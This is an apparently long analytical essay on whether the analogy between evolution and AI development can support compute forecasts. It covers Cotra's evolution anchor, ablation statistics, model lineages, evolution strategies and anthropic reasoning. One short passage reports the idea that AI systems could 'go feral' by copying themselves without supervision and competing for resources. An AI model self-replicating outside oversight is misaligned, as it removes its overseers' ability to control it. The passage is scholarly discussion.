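| Variation | Normally one set of parameters, so no population | Researchers try different architectures, data and training methods | People publish many models and modified versions of them |
| Inheritance | Each update starts from the parameters left by the last | New models reuse most of an earlier design | Modified versions usually start from the original's parameters |
| Differences in reproduction | None, since each step has a single successor | Researchers keep the designs that score well | People download, modify and buy some models more than others |

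A training run does not meet the conditions for natural selection. Gradient descent normally updates one set of parameters and calculates one successor at each step, so there are no variants to compete. Formulas from population genetics therefore don't apply to it. For example, with no variation, the limit on information gain that Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved is zero bits per generation, yet the model learns.

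Design changes and the spread of models meet the conditions for natural selection, but only loosely. Boudry and Friederich treat these conditions as a minimum and follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks cases from textbook examples of natural selection to marginal ones. In textbook examples, changes are small and made without foresight, and traits pass only from parents to offspring. Engineers make large changes, partly understand the effects in advance and borrow ideas from anyone. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so nearly all the variation among models comes from deliberate changes by people.

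### Forecasts that switch between levels

Suppose a company makes 100,000 parameter updates in a month-long training run and releases a new model once a year, while a human generation takes about 20 years. A forecaster who counts each update as a generation will calculate that AI evolves 24 million times as fast as humans, but one who counts each new model as a generation will calculate that it evolves only 20 times as fast.

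A forecaster can usefully count either updates or releases, but can't combine the rate of one with the improvement from the other. A typical update changes almost nothing, even though a new model may be clearly more capable than the last. Multiplying 1.2 million updates a year by the gain from one release to the next would overstate progress by a factor of about a million.

Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP includes the computation done by every animal on every failed branch of evolution, but forecasters compare it with the training compute of one successful model. The closer counterpart would be all the computation AI researchers have ever used, including on abandoned experiments. If that total stayed at 100 times the largest single run and both grew tenfold every two years, the total would reach 10^41 FLOP four years before the largest run did.

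An argument can also go wrong by switching between definitions of natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will make advanced AI selfish, because AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and evolution usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have kept the obedient dogs and killed or sterilised many of the aggressive ones, and the resulting dogs are often the opposite of selfish. Hendrycks establishes that selection occurs in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his conclusion depends on the narrower sense, in which nobody controls who reproduces.

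### How each difference changes a forecast

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of each change. Researchers can't calculate which new design to try, but they can rule out many bad ideas without building them. Both methods reduce the number of trials and therefore the computation needed to develop AI. Estimating the size of that reduction is a separate and difficult problem.

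Improvements can also move between unrelated lines of AI research. Octopuses and vertebrates had to evolve their eyes separately because neither could use the other's genes, whereas a team working on images can adopt a method from translation as soon as somebody publishes it. Bacteria can also take in working DNA from other bacteria, as the forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow right* points out, but this is far rarer among animals, whose nervous systems account for all of Cotra's total. Copying lowers the requirement because fewer groups have to repeat the same search. It also means a forecaster shouldn't count research groups as independent attempts, since they try many of the same ideas at the same time.

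Evolution passes on little of what animals learn during their lives. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much is lost. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection acts once. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would still accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The calculation assumes that one update in a brain adds at least as much information as one generation of selection. Nobody has measured either quantity in this way, and population-genetics estimates for selection range from less than one bit per generation to hundreds, so the 100,000 figure is an illustration and can't be used as a conversion rate.

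A model adapted from an earlier one starts with everything its parent learned. This suggests that the evolution anchor is too high, because it counts billions of animals relearning the same things. But Pope concedes that developers train each new leading model from scratch, which also repeats a lot of learning. Adapted models can also lose what they inherit. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes how a neural network trained on a new task can lose its ability to do the old one, because gradient descent adjusts the same parameters to reduce only the new error. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this repeats some of the old learning. Inherited knowledge therefore saves less computation than Pope's comparison of brains and genes suggests.

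Engineers can also choose to reward correct answers directly, which lowers the requirement further. But they can reward only what they can measure, and a forecast of transformative AI concerns effects on the economy, which no training program measures. If better test scores stop leading to more useful work, the requirement for transformative AI will be higher than the test results imply.

The designers' choice of objective lasts only while people decide which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Selection would then favour whatever helped them spread, as it does in wild animals. They think market competition alone doesn't have this effect, because customers and companies still choose products for their own reasons.

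Language models also start with text that records the results of thousands of years of human thinking. Early humans had no such store. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, describes their position as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which people who shared ideas and people who listened gained nothing without each other.

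The text could represent roughly 10^35 FLOP of human thinking, assuming that about 100 billion people have ever been born and that each used 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for a brain's first 32 years. This is an overestimate, since many of them died as children and few wrote anything down. It is about five billion times the training compute of GPT-4, but only a millionth of the evolution anchor. Adding the compute behind human culture to a model's training would therefore make little difference to a forecast based on all of evolution, but a large difference to one based on the lifetime anchor, which compares a model with one human brain. A person also learns from culture, but a model reads far more of it than any person could.

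Text doesn't provide a shortcut to every human ability. Erden doubts that anyone will soon have a dataset of physical interactions as large as the internet's store of writing. This lack of data may partly explain why household robots lag behind language models. Language models may still have more to learn from existing text, though. One commenter under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that the internet becomes much more useful to a reader who can tell which parts are reliable.

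Research effort and spending vary more than natural selection's resources did. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a nearly constant rate, while a company can spend ten times as much on its next model or cancel it. Pope notes that each leading model has used several times as much computation as the one before. A ratio of years of evolution to years of engineering, like Moravec's ten million to one, would have to change whenever budgets did. Changes in spending can move a forecast in either direction, so forecasters have to predict spending separately.

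### Comparing design changes with mutations

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tries to measure how closely AI design resembles evolution. The study uses ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one component of a working model and see how its performance changes. Spiro treats each removal or alteration as a mutation and the resulting change in performance as its effect on fitness. The data consist of 935 ablations from 161 papers. Spiro collected 140 of the ablations by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795.

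In 568 of the experiments, researchers removed a whole component, which Spiro compares to disabling a gene. Performance fell in 68 percent of these cases, hardly changed in 19 percent and improved in 13 percent. The table compares these results with those for some of the organisms in the study. The last column shows how much each organism's distribution of effects differs in shape from the AI distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1.

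| Source of the changes | Harmful | Beneficial | Difference in shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 68% | 13% | – |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 3% | 0.07 |
| Yeast | 60% | 3% | 0.09 |
| Virus φ6 | 72% | 4% | 0.15 |
| Virus VSV | 69% | 4% | 0.19 |
| Human | 55% | 5% | 0.20 |

Spiro concludes that the statistics of evolution depend on which designs are possible, not how the search works. On this interpretation, people and natural selection search similar landscapes, but people find good changes more often, 13 percent of the time compared with 1 to 6 percent in biology.

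But ablations are poor evidence of how often people find good changes. Researchers usually remove a component to show that the model needs it, so they don't expect the model to improve. The 13 percent is the share of removals that happened to help, not the success rate of new ideas. Even if it were a success rate, it would be only 2 to 13 times the biological figure, and it doesn't measure how large each improvement was.

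The 13 percent may also be wrong. None of the 140 ablations that Spiro collected by hand was beneficial, compared with 15.3 percent of those that the language model extracted. Spiro attributes the difference to substitutions, which can improve a model and appear only in the extracted set. But substitutions can't explain the 13 percent, which covers only removals. Thirteen percent of 568 removals is about 74, and none of these came from the hand-collected set, so about 17 percent of the other 428 must have been beneficial.

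The gap could have arisen because Spiro's hand-collected examples came from landmark papers, whose authors may have reported only the components that mattered. The language model may also have made mistakes. Another possible cause is that Spiro's formula counts a higher score as an improvement. This is wrong for measures such as error rate unless somebody reverses the sign, and the description of the method doesn't mention doing so. Until someone checks the extracted entries against the original papers, the true share of helpful removals could be anywhere from almost none to somewhat above 13 percent.

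The similarity in shape is weaker than the table suggests. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the biological cases, VSV and one gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. For the others, including the fruit fly and yeast, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. Spiro then rescaled the data to remove differences in average and spread. The hand-collected and extracted AI data differ by 0.287, more than the AI data differ from any organism in the study, though the two comparisons may not have used the same rescaling. The number that summarises the shape of the distribution of harmful effects is 0.65 for AI, which is slightly above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although Spiro describes it as within that range.

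Even if the shapes were similar, that would not show that the mechanism is irrelevant, because removing a part from any finely tuned machine usually does harm, and a few parts matter far more than the rest. Spiro acknowledges that deliberate faults in ordinary software produce a similar pattern, and relies on two further resemblances to argue for evolution. One is that separate research groups invented 14 features of AI designs three to five times each, as separate animal lineages evolved eyes. But those researchers read each other's papers, and Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits.

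The other resemblance is the growth in the number of named architectures. Spiro listed 125 that appeared from 2012 to 2024 and fitted an S-curve that levels off at about 142. A running total can only rise, so many smooth curves will fit it closely. The latest architectures have also had less time to become well known, so growth in any such list would appear to slow near the end. Even if the curve is right, it forecasts only the number of named architectures. It doesn't imply that AI ability has reached 88 percent of its limit, because developers can improve a model greatly without giving its architecture a new name.

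A better test would make random changes and engineers' proposed changes to the same set of models, then compare the results. Spiro instead compares different mechanisms of change acting on different things. The data do support the modest conclusion that removing part of a well-tuned design usually does harm, in AI as in biology. They don't include a rate of progress or an amount of computation, so forecasters can't use them to estimate a date.

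### Family trees of published models

The best data on inheritance among AI models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models there were made from others. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants spanning five generations. Its 18 direct offspring were five fine-tuned (further trained) versions and 13 compressed ones. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

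Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a short description listing its task, languages, licence and other properties, as a stand-in for DNA. If mutation were random and every child changed 10 percent of its parent's traits, it would share 90 percent of them with the parent but only about 81 percent with a sibling. On Hugging Face, however, siblings were more alike than parent and child, because developers working separately had changed the same parent in similar ways.

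The changes also had consistent directions. About 15 percent of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Task labels differed in 23 percent of cases, and lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. This is good evidence that variation among published models is directed, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the metadata contains no parameters and some of the resemblance may come from shared software. For example, about 30 percent of the modified models have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated".

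Developers sometimes merge the parameters of several models, so the new model has more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction, but they found merges to be rare and left them out of the family comparison. A later study, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), includes them in a set of 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. With merges, the family tree becomes a network, and a forecaster can no longer treat its branches as separate lines of descent.

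Neither dataset tracks progress in AI ability. The most downloaded model in the 2025 data detects explicit images, which helps website moderators but is not a step towards human-level intelligence. The records also leave out much of the inheritance that matters for ability. When a company releases a small and a large model built to the same design, Hugging Face lists them as two unrelated founders. The ten largest families grew along S-curves, but fitting a curve to their growth would predict the families' popularity, not the abilities of later models.

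### The dispute over evolution and training

The best argument for the analogy is that natural selection and gradient descent both search by local improvement and are mathematically similar. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the ones that raise fitness point, on average, in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent calculates that direction, while selection finds it through many noisy trials. The two would then differ mainly in efficiency, and a forecaster could correct for that with a single factor.

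This argument works only if both searches are looking for the same kind of thing, and Byrnes thinks they are not. Evolution searched for a genome, which builds a brain that then has to learn almost everything it knows. Training searches for the knowledge itself. He therefore matches the parts differently:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers who write the code |
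| The genome | The code for building and training a model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained model behaves |

Byrnes expects engineers to keep the role that natural selection had, partly because of how they have worked before. People who built flying machines studied wings and air instead of breeding thousands of generations of machines. People wrote the well-known learning algorithms themselves and used automated search only to adjust a few settings.

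He also argues that an automated search for learning algorithms would be too slow. Suppose a program tries out new algorithms, and each needs several months to show whether it can learn to understand the world. If the program tested them one after another, it would have only a few dozen results after ten years, far too few to design an algorithm from nothing. Instead of waiting, programmers would study each result, work out what had gone wrong and fix it. Running many candidates in parallel would help, but each would need as much computation as a full training run.

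Byrnes says the analogy might hold in one case, where gradient descent produces a model that already knows a great deal and can keep adding to its knowledge without further changes to its parameters. He thought this unlikely, but the best language models now come closer to it when they learn an unfamiliar game with their parameters fixed. Erden regards such adaptation as temporary because it leaves the model unchanged, and the model can use the lessons later only if software saves them as text. Byrnes's objection to the analogy is weaker than when he made it, though people still design the algorithms responsible for most of the learning.

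Pope objects to the comparison because evolution and AI development divide their effort differently. In evolution, each animal took billions of learning steps for every step of selection, then lost nearly all of what it had learned when it died. AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run, and no sensible developer would train and delete millions of small models to make one slight change to the design. Pope doubted that all of OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4's design took as much computation as the final run. He mainly disputes the claim that AI will make a sudden jump as humans did, but he also concludes more broadly that if the mechanism behind the human jump is absent from AI, "there's no reason to reference evolution at all when forecasting AI development rates".

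That goes further than his argument supports. Pope gives good reasons not to expect the same cause to make AI repeat a particular event, but a forecast that uses evolution in another way doesn't depend on that cause. To use 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound, for example, a forecaster only has to claim that engineers could imitate evolution if every better method failed.

### Numbers a forecaster can still use

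The upper bound is the most defensible use of the comparison because it doesn't require AI development to resemble evolution. Directed changes, copying, inherited knowledge, a chosen objective and existing text would all let engineers succeed with less computation than evolution used. The bound could still be wrong for other reasons, such as the computation needed to simulate a world or the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky.

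Without a correction for those same savings, 10^41 FLOP has little support as a central estimate. If Byrnes's matching is right, it is also the wrong total to correct, because training corresponds to learning within a lifetime and should be compared with the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP, which is seventeen orders of magnitude lower. That amount was too low for the methods of 2023, which suggests that their learning algorithms were much less efficient than the brain's. The remaining work would then be to find better algorithms. A forecaster would have to estimate how long researchers need for that, and counting the computation done by nematodes doesn't help with that estimate.

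Byrnes's matching also changes what the genome's 750 megabytes represent, which Cotra used as a parameter count. If the genome corresponds to code, its size is an upper limit on how much code a humanlike learner needs, apart from what the cell and its chemistry contribute. The code for training a language model is usually much shorter, so length probably isn't what stops engineers from writing better code. The limit can't be used to estimate how long it will take to find the right code.

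Rates are the evolutionary numbers that transfer least well to AI. The number of bits gained per generation applies only to a breeding population, and Moravec's ratio changes with research budgets. A forecaster can still use growth rates measured within AI, such as the yearly increase in training compute, but these depend on company budgets and computer hardware, not on evolution.

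## Estimating how much more efficiently engineers can search

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection did. In Cotra's description, human designs and training methods do little better than a simulation of natural selection that starts from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. To replace this assumption with an estimate, a forecaster treats each advantage engineers have as a factor and divides by all of them:

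required FLOP = 10^41 / (S₁ × S₂ × S₃ × …)

Reaching GPT-4's training compute of 2.1×10^25 FLOP would take nearly sixteen orders of magnitude.

The only estimate of the total saving in the literature is Shulman and Bostrom's remark that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applying these savings to Cotra's figure leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last can't be right, because the K computer performed that many operations in one second. But Shulman and Bostrom were correcting their own estimate for simulated brains, which runs up to about 3×10^51 FLOP. Reducing that by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3×10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-4 used. A saving meant to correct one total can therefore give an impossibly low result when a forecaster applies it to a smaller one.

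### The proposed savings

| Saving | Proposed by | Reason | Does 10^41 already leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller populations | Cotra | Food and space determined how many animals lived, whatever number was best for the search | No |
| Clearer measures of fitness | Cotra | Luck decides much of who survives | No |
| Shorter tests | Shulman and Bostrom | Testing an animal can take less computation than simulating its whole life | No |
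| Selection for intelligence alone | Shulman and Bostrom | Much selection went into other traits, such as resistance to parasites | No |
| Fewer useless mutations | Shulman and Bostrom | Nature keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal | No |
| No need to evolve metabolism | Shulman and Bostrom | Computers run on electricity | Mostly, because the cell's energy chemistry is older than neurons |
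| A later starting point | Shulman and Bostrom | The important discoveries may all lie in nervous systems | Yes, the count starts with the first neurons |

Neither source gives a figure for any single row. The rough arithmetic below suggests how large the figures might be, but every input is an assumption chosen for illustration.

Suppose engineers needed only a million animals at a time and gave each one a brain as powerful as a human's for the whole 10^16 seconds. The total would be 10^6 × 10^15 × 10^16 = 10^37 FLOP, a reduction of four orders of magnitude. But a smaller population produces fewer useful variants. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a limit on the information gained per generation, and this limit is proportional to population size. If selection was working near that limit, a population a thousandth the size would need a thousand times as many generations, which would cancel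 the reduction.

Clearer measures of fitness are a more reliable source of savings. If a mutation raises an animal's chance of surviving from 50 to 51 percent, it takes about 20,000 animals with the mutation and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from luck. The number needed falls with the square of the signal's clarity, so a test that showed the same mutation's effect ten times as clearly would need only 200 of each, a saving of two orders of magnitude.

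Replacing a one-year life with a one-hour test would save nearly four orders of magnitude of computation. But a test that short could not detect an ability that takes a year to show, so it would not work if the effective horizon is long. The tests would also have to take place in simulation. Shulman and Bostrom considered letting evolved programs control robots in the real world and calculated that important developments might then take millions of years.

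If one percent of past selection acted on intelligence, selecting only for intelligence could shorten the search at most a hundredfold, but nobody knows the true percentage. Engineers could also arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a design that works at first but can't be improved. They could also start the search at a later point in evolution. Because Cotra assumed a constant population, starting halfway through the history of nervous systems would only halve the total. Starting six million years ago, around when human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, would reduce it by a factor of 100, but engineers would first have to build something like an ape.

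Multiplying these factors together would overstate the total efficiency gain because some of them overlap. For example, large populations are one way natural selection averages out luck, so an engineer who has removed the luck already has part of the benefit of a smaller population.

### Why gradients need fewer trials

The largest saving may come from replacing random changes with gradients. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, both currently 0. The best values are 3 and −1, and the error is

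(a − 3)² + (b + 1)²

which is now 10. A random mutation might raise both parameters by 0.4. The error falls to 8.72, so selection keeps the change, even though b has moved the wrong way. The score is a single number and can't reveal which parameter was responsible.

The gradient has one entry for each parameter, here −6 for a and +2 for b, so the training program should raise a, lower b, and change a three times as much. A step of one tenth of the gradient gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.2, and the error falls to 6.4.

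The difference is modest with two parameters but grows with the size of the model. Suppose the error is again the squared distance from the best values, now with d parameters. A change in a random direction removes on average only 1/d of the error, even with the ideal step length. For a million parameters, halving the error takes about 700,000 random trials. The gradient of this error points straight at the best values, and calculating it takes about three times as much computation as one trial. The advantage is therefore more than 200,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude. For a billion parameters, it is a thousand times greater.

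This example overstates the advantage of gradients. Real networks have curved and uneven error surfaces, where following the gradient takes many steps. The example also assumes that every parameter matters equally. If a task depends on only a hundred combinations of parameters, the number of random trials needed depends mainly on those hundred directions rather than on the size of the model.

### Experiments with evolution strategies

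Evolution strategies are the evolutionary algorithms that researchers have most often tested against gradient methods on large networks. Each round has three steps:

1. The program makes N copies of the model and adds a small random number to every parameter in each copy.
2. It scores every copy on the task.
3. It averages the random changes, giving more weight to those that scored well, and moves the original model in the resulting direction.

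*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a broad class of problems this average approaches the true gradient as models grow, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. Evolution strategies and gradient descent then differ mainly in how many evaluations they need.

The modern work began in 2017, when Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks for simulated control tasks and video games. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method performed about as well as reinforcement learning but needed more experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and gradient updates make the rewarded ones more likely. Salimans's networks had at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed that random changes to billions of parameters would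 be hopeless.

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, for fine-tuning language models that gradient descent had already trained. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every method had the same number of practice evaluations, and the reinforcement learning methods also had their settings tuned separately for each model.

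| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases the evolution strategy reached the accuracy of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the evaluations. It also used only 30 copies per round, which by the formula for random directions should achieve almost nothing among billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few directions, which would explain the result, but they had not tested this.

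The experiment doesn't show that mutation beats gradients in general, because it compares two ways of coping with poor feedback. A Countdown answer is marked right or wrong only at the end, so in reinforcement learning the credit due to each of the model's words must be estimated, which makes the gradient noisy. One arithmetic puzzle is also a narrow basis for a ratio, and Sarkar and colleagues make the weaker claim that their own evolution strategy is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

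Training from scratch is a harder test. Sarkar and colleagues stored and applied the random changes using far less memory and computation, which made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. They then trained a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. At best, the model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, where lower is better. A different kind of network trained by gradient descent needed 3.58 bits, and large language models need less than one.

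The better score came from a population of 1,048,576, which requires at least that many evaluations per update. Gradient descent on the 16 text samples used in each round would take the equivalent of about 48 evaluations. For models of equal size, the evolution strategy therefore uses at least 20,000 times as much computation per update. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that training from scratch needs large populations, and that methods that test only one random direction at a time are unsuitable for it.

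Later work has made evolution strategies even more efficient. Sarkar and colleagues' version tests each random change and its exact opposite. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) replaced these two evaluations with one and compared the versions at equal training time in 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The new version did better in 11 and significantly worse in none. They compared evolution strategies only with each other, so the result doesn't measure how much computation gradients save, but it does mean that the efficiency of "evolution" on a computer depends on how it is programmed.

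### From these ratios to natural selection

The measured advantage of gradients ranges from a factor of less than one, for fine-tuning on Countdown, to perhaps 20,000 per update, for training from scratch. The second figure is more relevant because natural selection had no trained model to start from, but a forecaster still can't simply divide 10^41 by 20,000.

An evolution strategy makes better use of its trials than natural selection does. It scores every copy exactly and uses the results from bad copies as well as good ones. Natural selection scores an animal only by how many offspring it leaves in one life, under conditions no other animal shares exactly. The measured ratio therefore probably understates how much gradients would reduce the computation needed compared with natural selection. Sexual reproduction reduces this understatement, because it speeds up natural selection and the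 evolution strategy doesn't use it.

More basically, engineers may have no gradient to use. To calculate how a change in one gene affects reproduction, a program would have to trace the effect through the growth of a brain and every decision of a lifetime. Calculating a gradient is feasible when the task is to predict the next word. When success depends on years of events in a complicated world, engineers have to try variations and score the results, and they lose most of the efficiency that gradients provide.

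### What artificial evolution has not reproduced

These savings all assume that an artificial version of natural selection would work. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, reviewed the field's best results and found that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help, meaning one that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. In one project he considered typical, the system took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi" and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Another review he quotes found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

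Yampolskiy concluded that the problem takes too much computation for current methods. The small scale of the experiments supports him. One of the field's longest runs, which led to two patentable inventions, used a 1,000-node machine for 28.8 days. If each node performed a billion operations per second, a generous guess, the run used 2.5×10^18 FLOP. By Cotra's figures, the world's animals perform that much computation in less than a millionth of a second, so failure at this scale is almost no evidence about what 10^41 FLOP would achieve.

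Computer code is also unusually hard to evolve, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. Neural networks tolerate small changes, so the record of evolved software is weaker evidence about evolved networks. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose changes to programs, but these models learned from human code, which is a form of help that Yampolskiy's definition excludes.

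His other observation is harder to explain by a lack of computation. He argued that if evolutionary programs kept producing new and more complex results, scientists would leave them running indefinitely. Nobody does, because the results soon stop improving. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) wanted AI researchers to invest more in artificial evolution, but agreed that a continuing drive towards greater complexity is one of the main things it lacks. In nature, the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, and biologists disagree about why. If an artificial search levels off because it lacks whatever causes this increase, running it for longer won't help, and the real requirement could exceed 10^41 FLOP.

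One explanation that Hannun lists is that arms races between species drive complexity, as predators and prey force each other to improve. This conflicts directly with a proposal by Shulman and Bostrom, who count the arms race between immune systems and parasites as waste that engineers could remove. Removing that arms race might be harmless, but nobody knows which parts of the competition among animals were necessary for intelligence to evolve. An engineer who removes everything that looks irrelevant could end up with a simulation that needs little compute but in which nothing interesting evolves.

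The starting conditions raise a similar problem. Hannun describes a trade-off in which a designer who begins early in evolution has to specify little but needs a great deal of computation, while one who begins later saves computation but has to specify more, and may get it wrong. In nature, even the process that turns genes into bodies evolved, and it may have become better at producing useful variants. Most evolutionary algorithms fix this process in advance. Hannun suggests looking for the starting point that minimises

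A(S) + T(S)

where A is the size of the assumptions at starting point S and T is the computation needed from there. The two have no common unit, so nobody can solve this, and the graph of complexity that Hannun uses to choose a starting point is a personal judgement. It favours something like the first large multicellular organisms, roughly a billion years ago. That is earlier than the first neurons on Cotra's dating, so it offers no saving on her count.

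### Why Cotra left the centre at 10^41

Cotra's strongest evidence that engineers could improve on natural selection was AlphaStar, which played StarCraft well after about 10^23 FLOP of training. By her figures, animals collectively perform that much computation in less than a second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. The comparison is loose, because AlphaStar could only play StarCraft and evolution was producing millions of species at the same time, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to AlphaStar's narrowness alone.

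She still left the centre at 10^41, partly to make up for the omissions in her count. The savings and the omissions cancel only if they are about the same size, and she estimated neither. She also wanted to allow for machine learning researchers who would expect the requirement to exceed evolution's total. She put the probability that it does at about 10 percent.

Her best reason is that a saving of more than a thousandfold would have put the evolution anchor below 10^38 FLOP, her estimate for another anchor, an ordinary neural network trained by gradient descent with a one-year horizon. That would conflict with the evolution anchor's premise that engineers' search methods are less efficient than gradient descent. On this reasoning, the neural network estimates already include the saving from gradients, and only other savings, such as smaller populations and clearer tests, could justify lowering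 the evolution anchor. A forecaster who also lowers it for gradients, while keeping the neural network estimates in the same forecast, counts the same possibility twice.

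## Correcting for the fact that intelligence did evolve here

Better search methods would lower the requirement below 10^41 FLOP, but it could also be higher if evolution was lucky on Earth, because the estimate comes from a planet where the search succeeded. If natural selection produces human-level intelligence on only one in a trillion planets like Earth, engineers who repeated one planet's worth of evolution would almost certainly fail. But as Shulman and Bostrom objected to Chalmers, people on a successful planet would see that intelligence had evolved there, however rare such planets were.

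The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where conditions allowed them to. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably have found themselves on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it evolved, however hard that was.

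Shulman and Bostrom contrast sonar with intelligence. Suppose someone initially gives equal odds to sonar existing on 1 percent and on 100 percent of the planets that have observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. But every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if that happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Whether people can learn anything from their own existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning.

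### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that, all else equal, people should take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. One of them, who knows the set-up, then learns that her room is among the first ten.

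| Rule | Before she learns her room number | After she learns it is among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
| With self-indication | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

With self-sampling alone, only the room number matters. Everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. With self-indication, she starts out favouring tails because tails creates more people, and the room number then cancels that advantage.

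Self-indication gives an extreme answer when applied to planets. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has vastly more observers than one where it evolves on only one living planet in 10^1000, so people should consider the first about 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this factor would overwhelm almost any evidence. Even if biology made it look a trillion trillion times as probable that intelligence is hard to evolve, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not.

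The self-indication assumption doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy as possible, because it counts only observers who see what humans see. Humans live on a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear, and they see no other civilisations. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not extremely rare. The correction for luck would then be modest.

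Many people reject the self-indication rule because it implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the rule would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet has an enormous number of copies "on other planes". The choice of rule also changes conclusions about life elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that people should be almost certain that humanity's descendants could one day meet many expanding civilisations if they use self-indication, but about 85 percent confident that there are none to meet if they use one version of self-sampling.

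A forecaster who wants an upper bound should use self-sampling, because a bound has to hold in the less favourable case. Under self-sampling, the fact that intelligence evolved here is not by itself evidence of how hard it was to evolve. The dates of the main evolutionary steps and the abilities of other species are still informative.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. On Earth it took about 4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make complex life impossible in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, it would probably have appeared early in Earth's history. If it usually takes much longer,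 most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable, typically late in that period, as on Earth.

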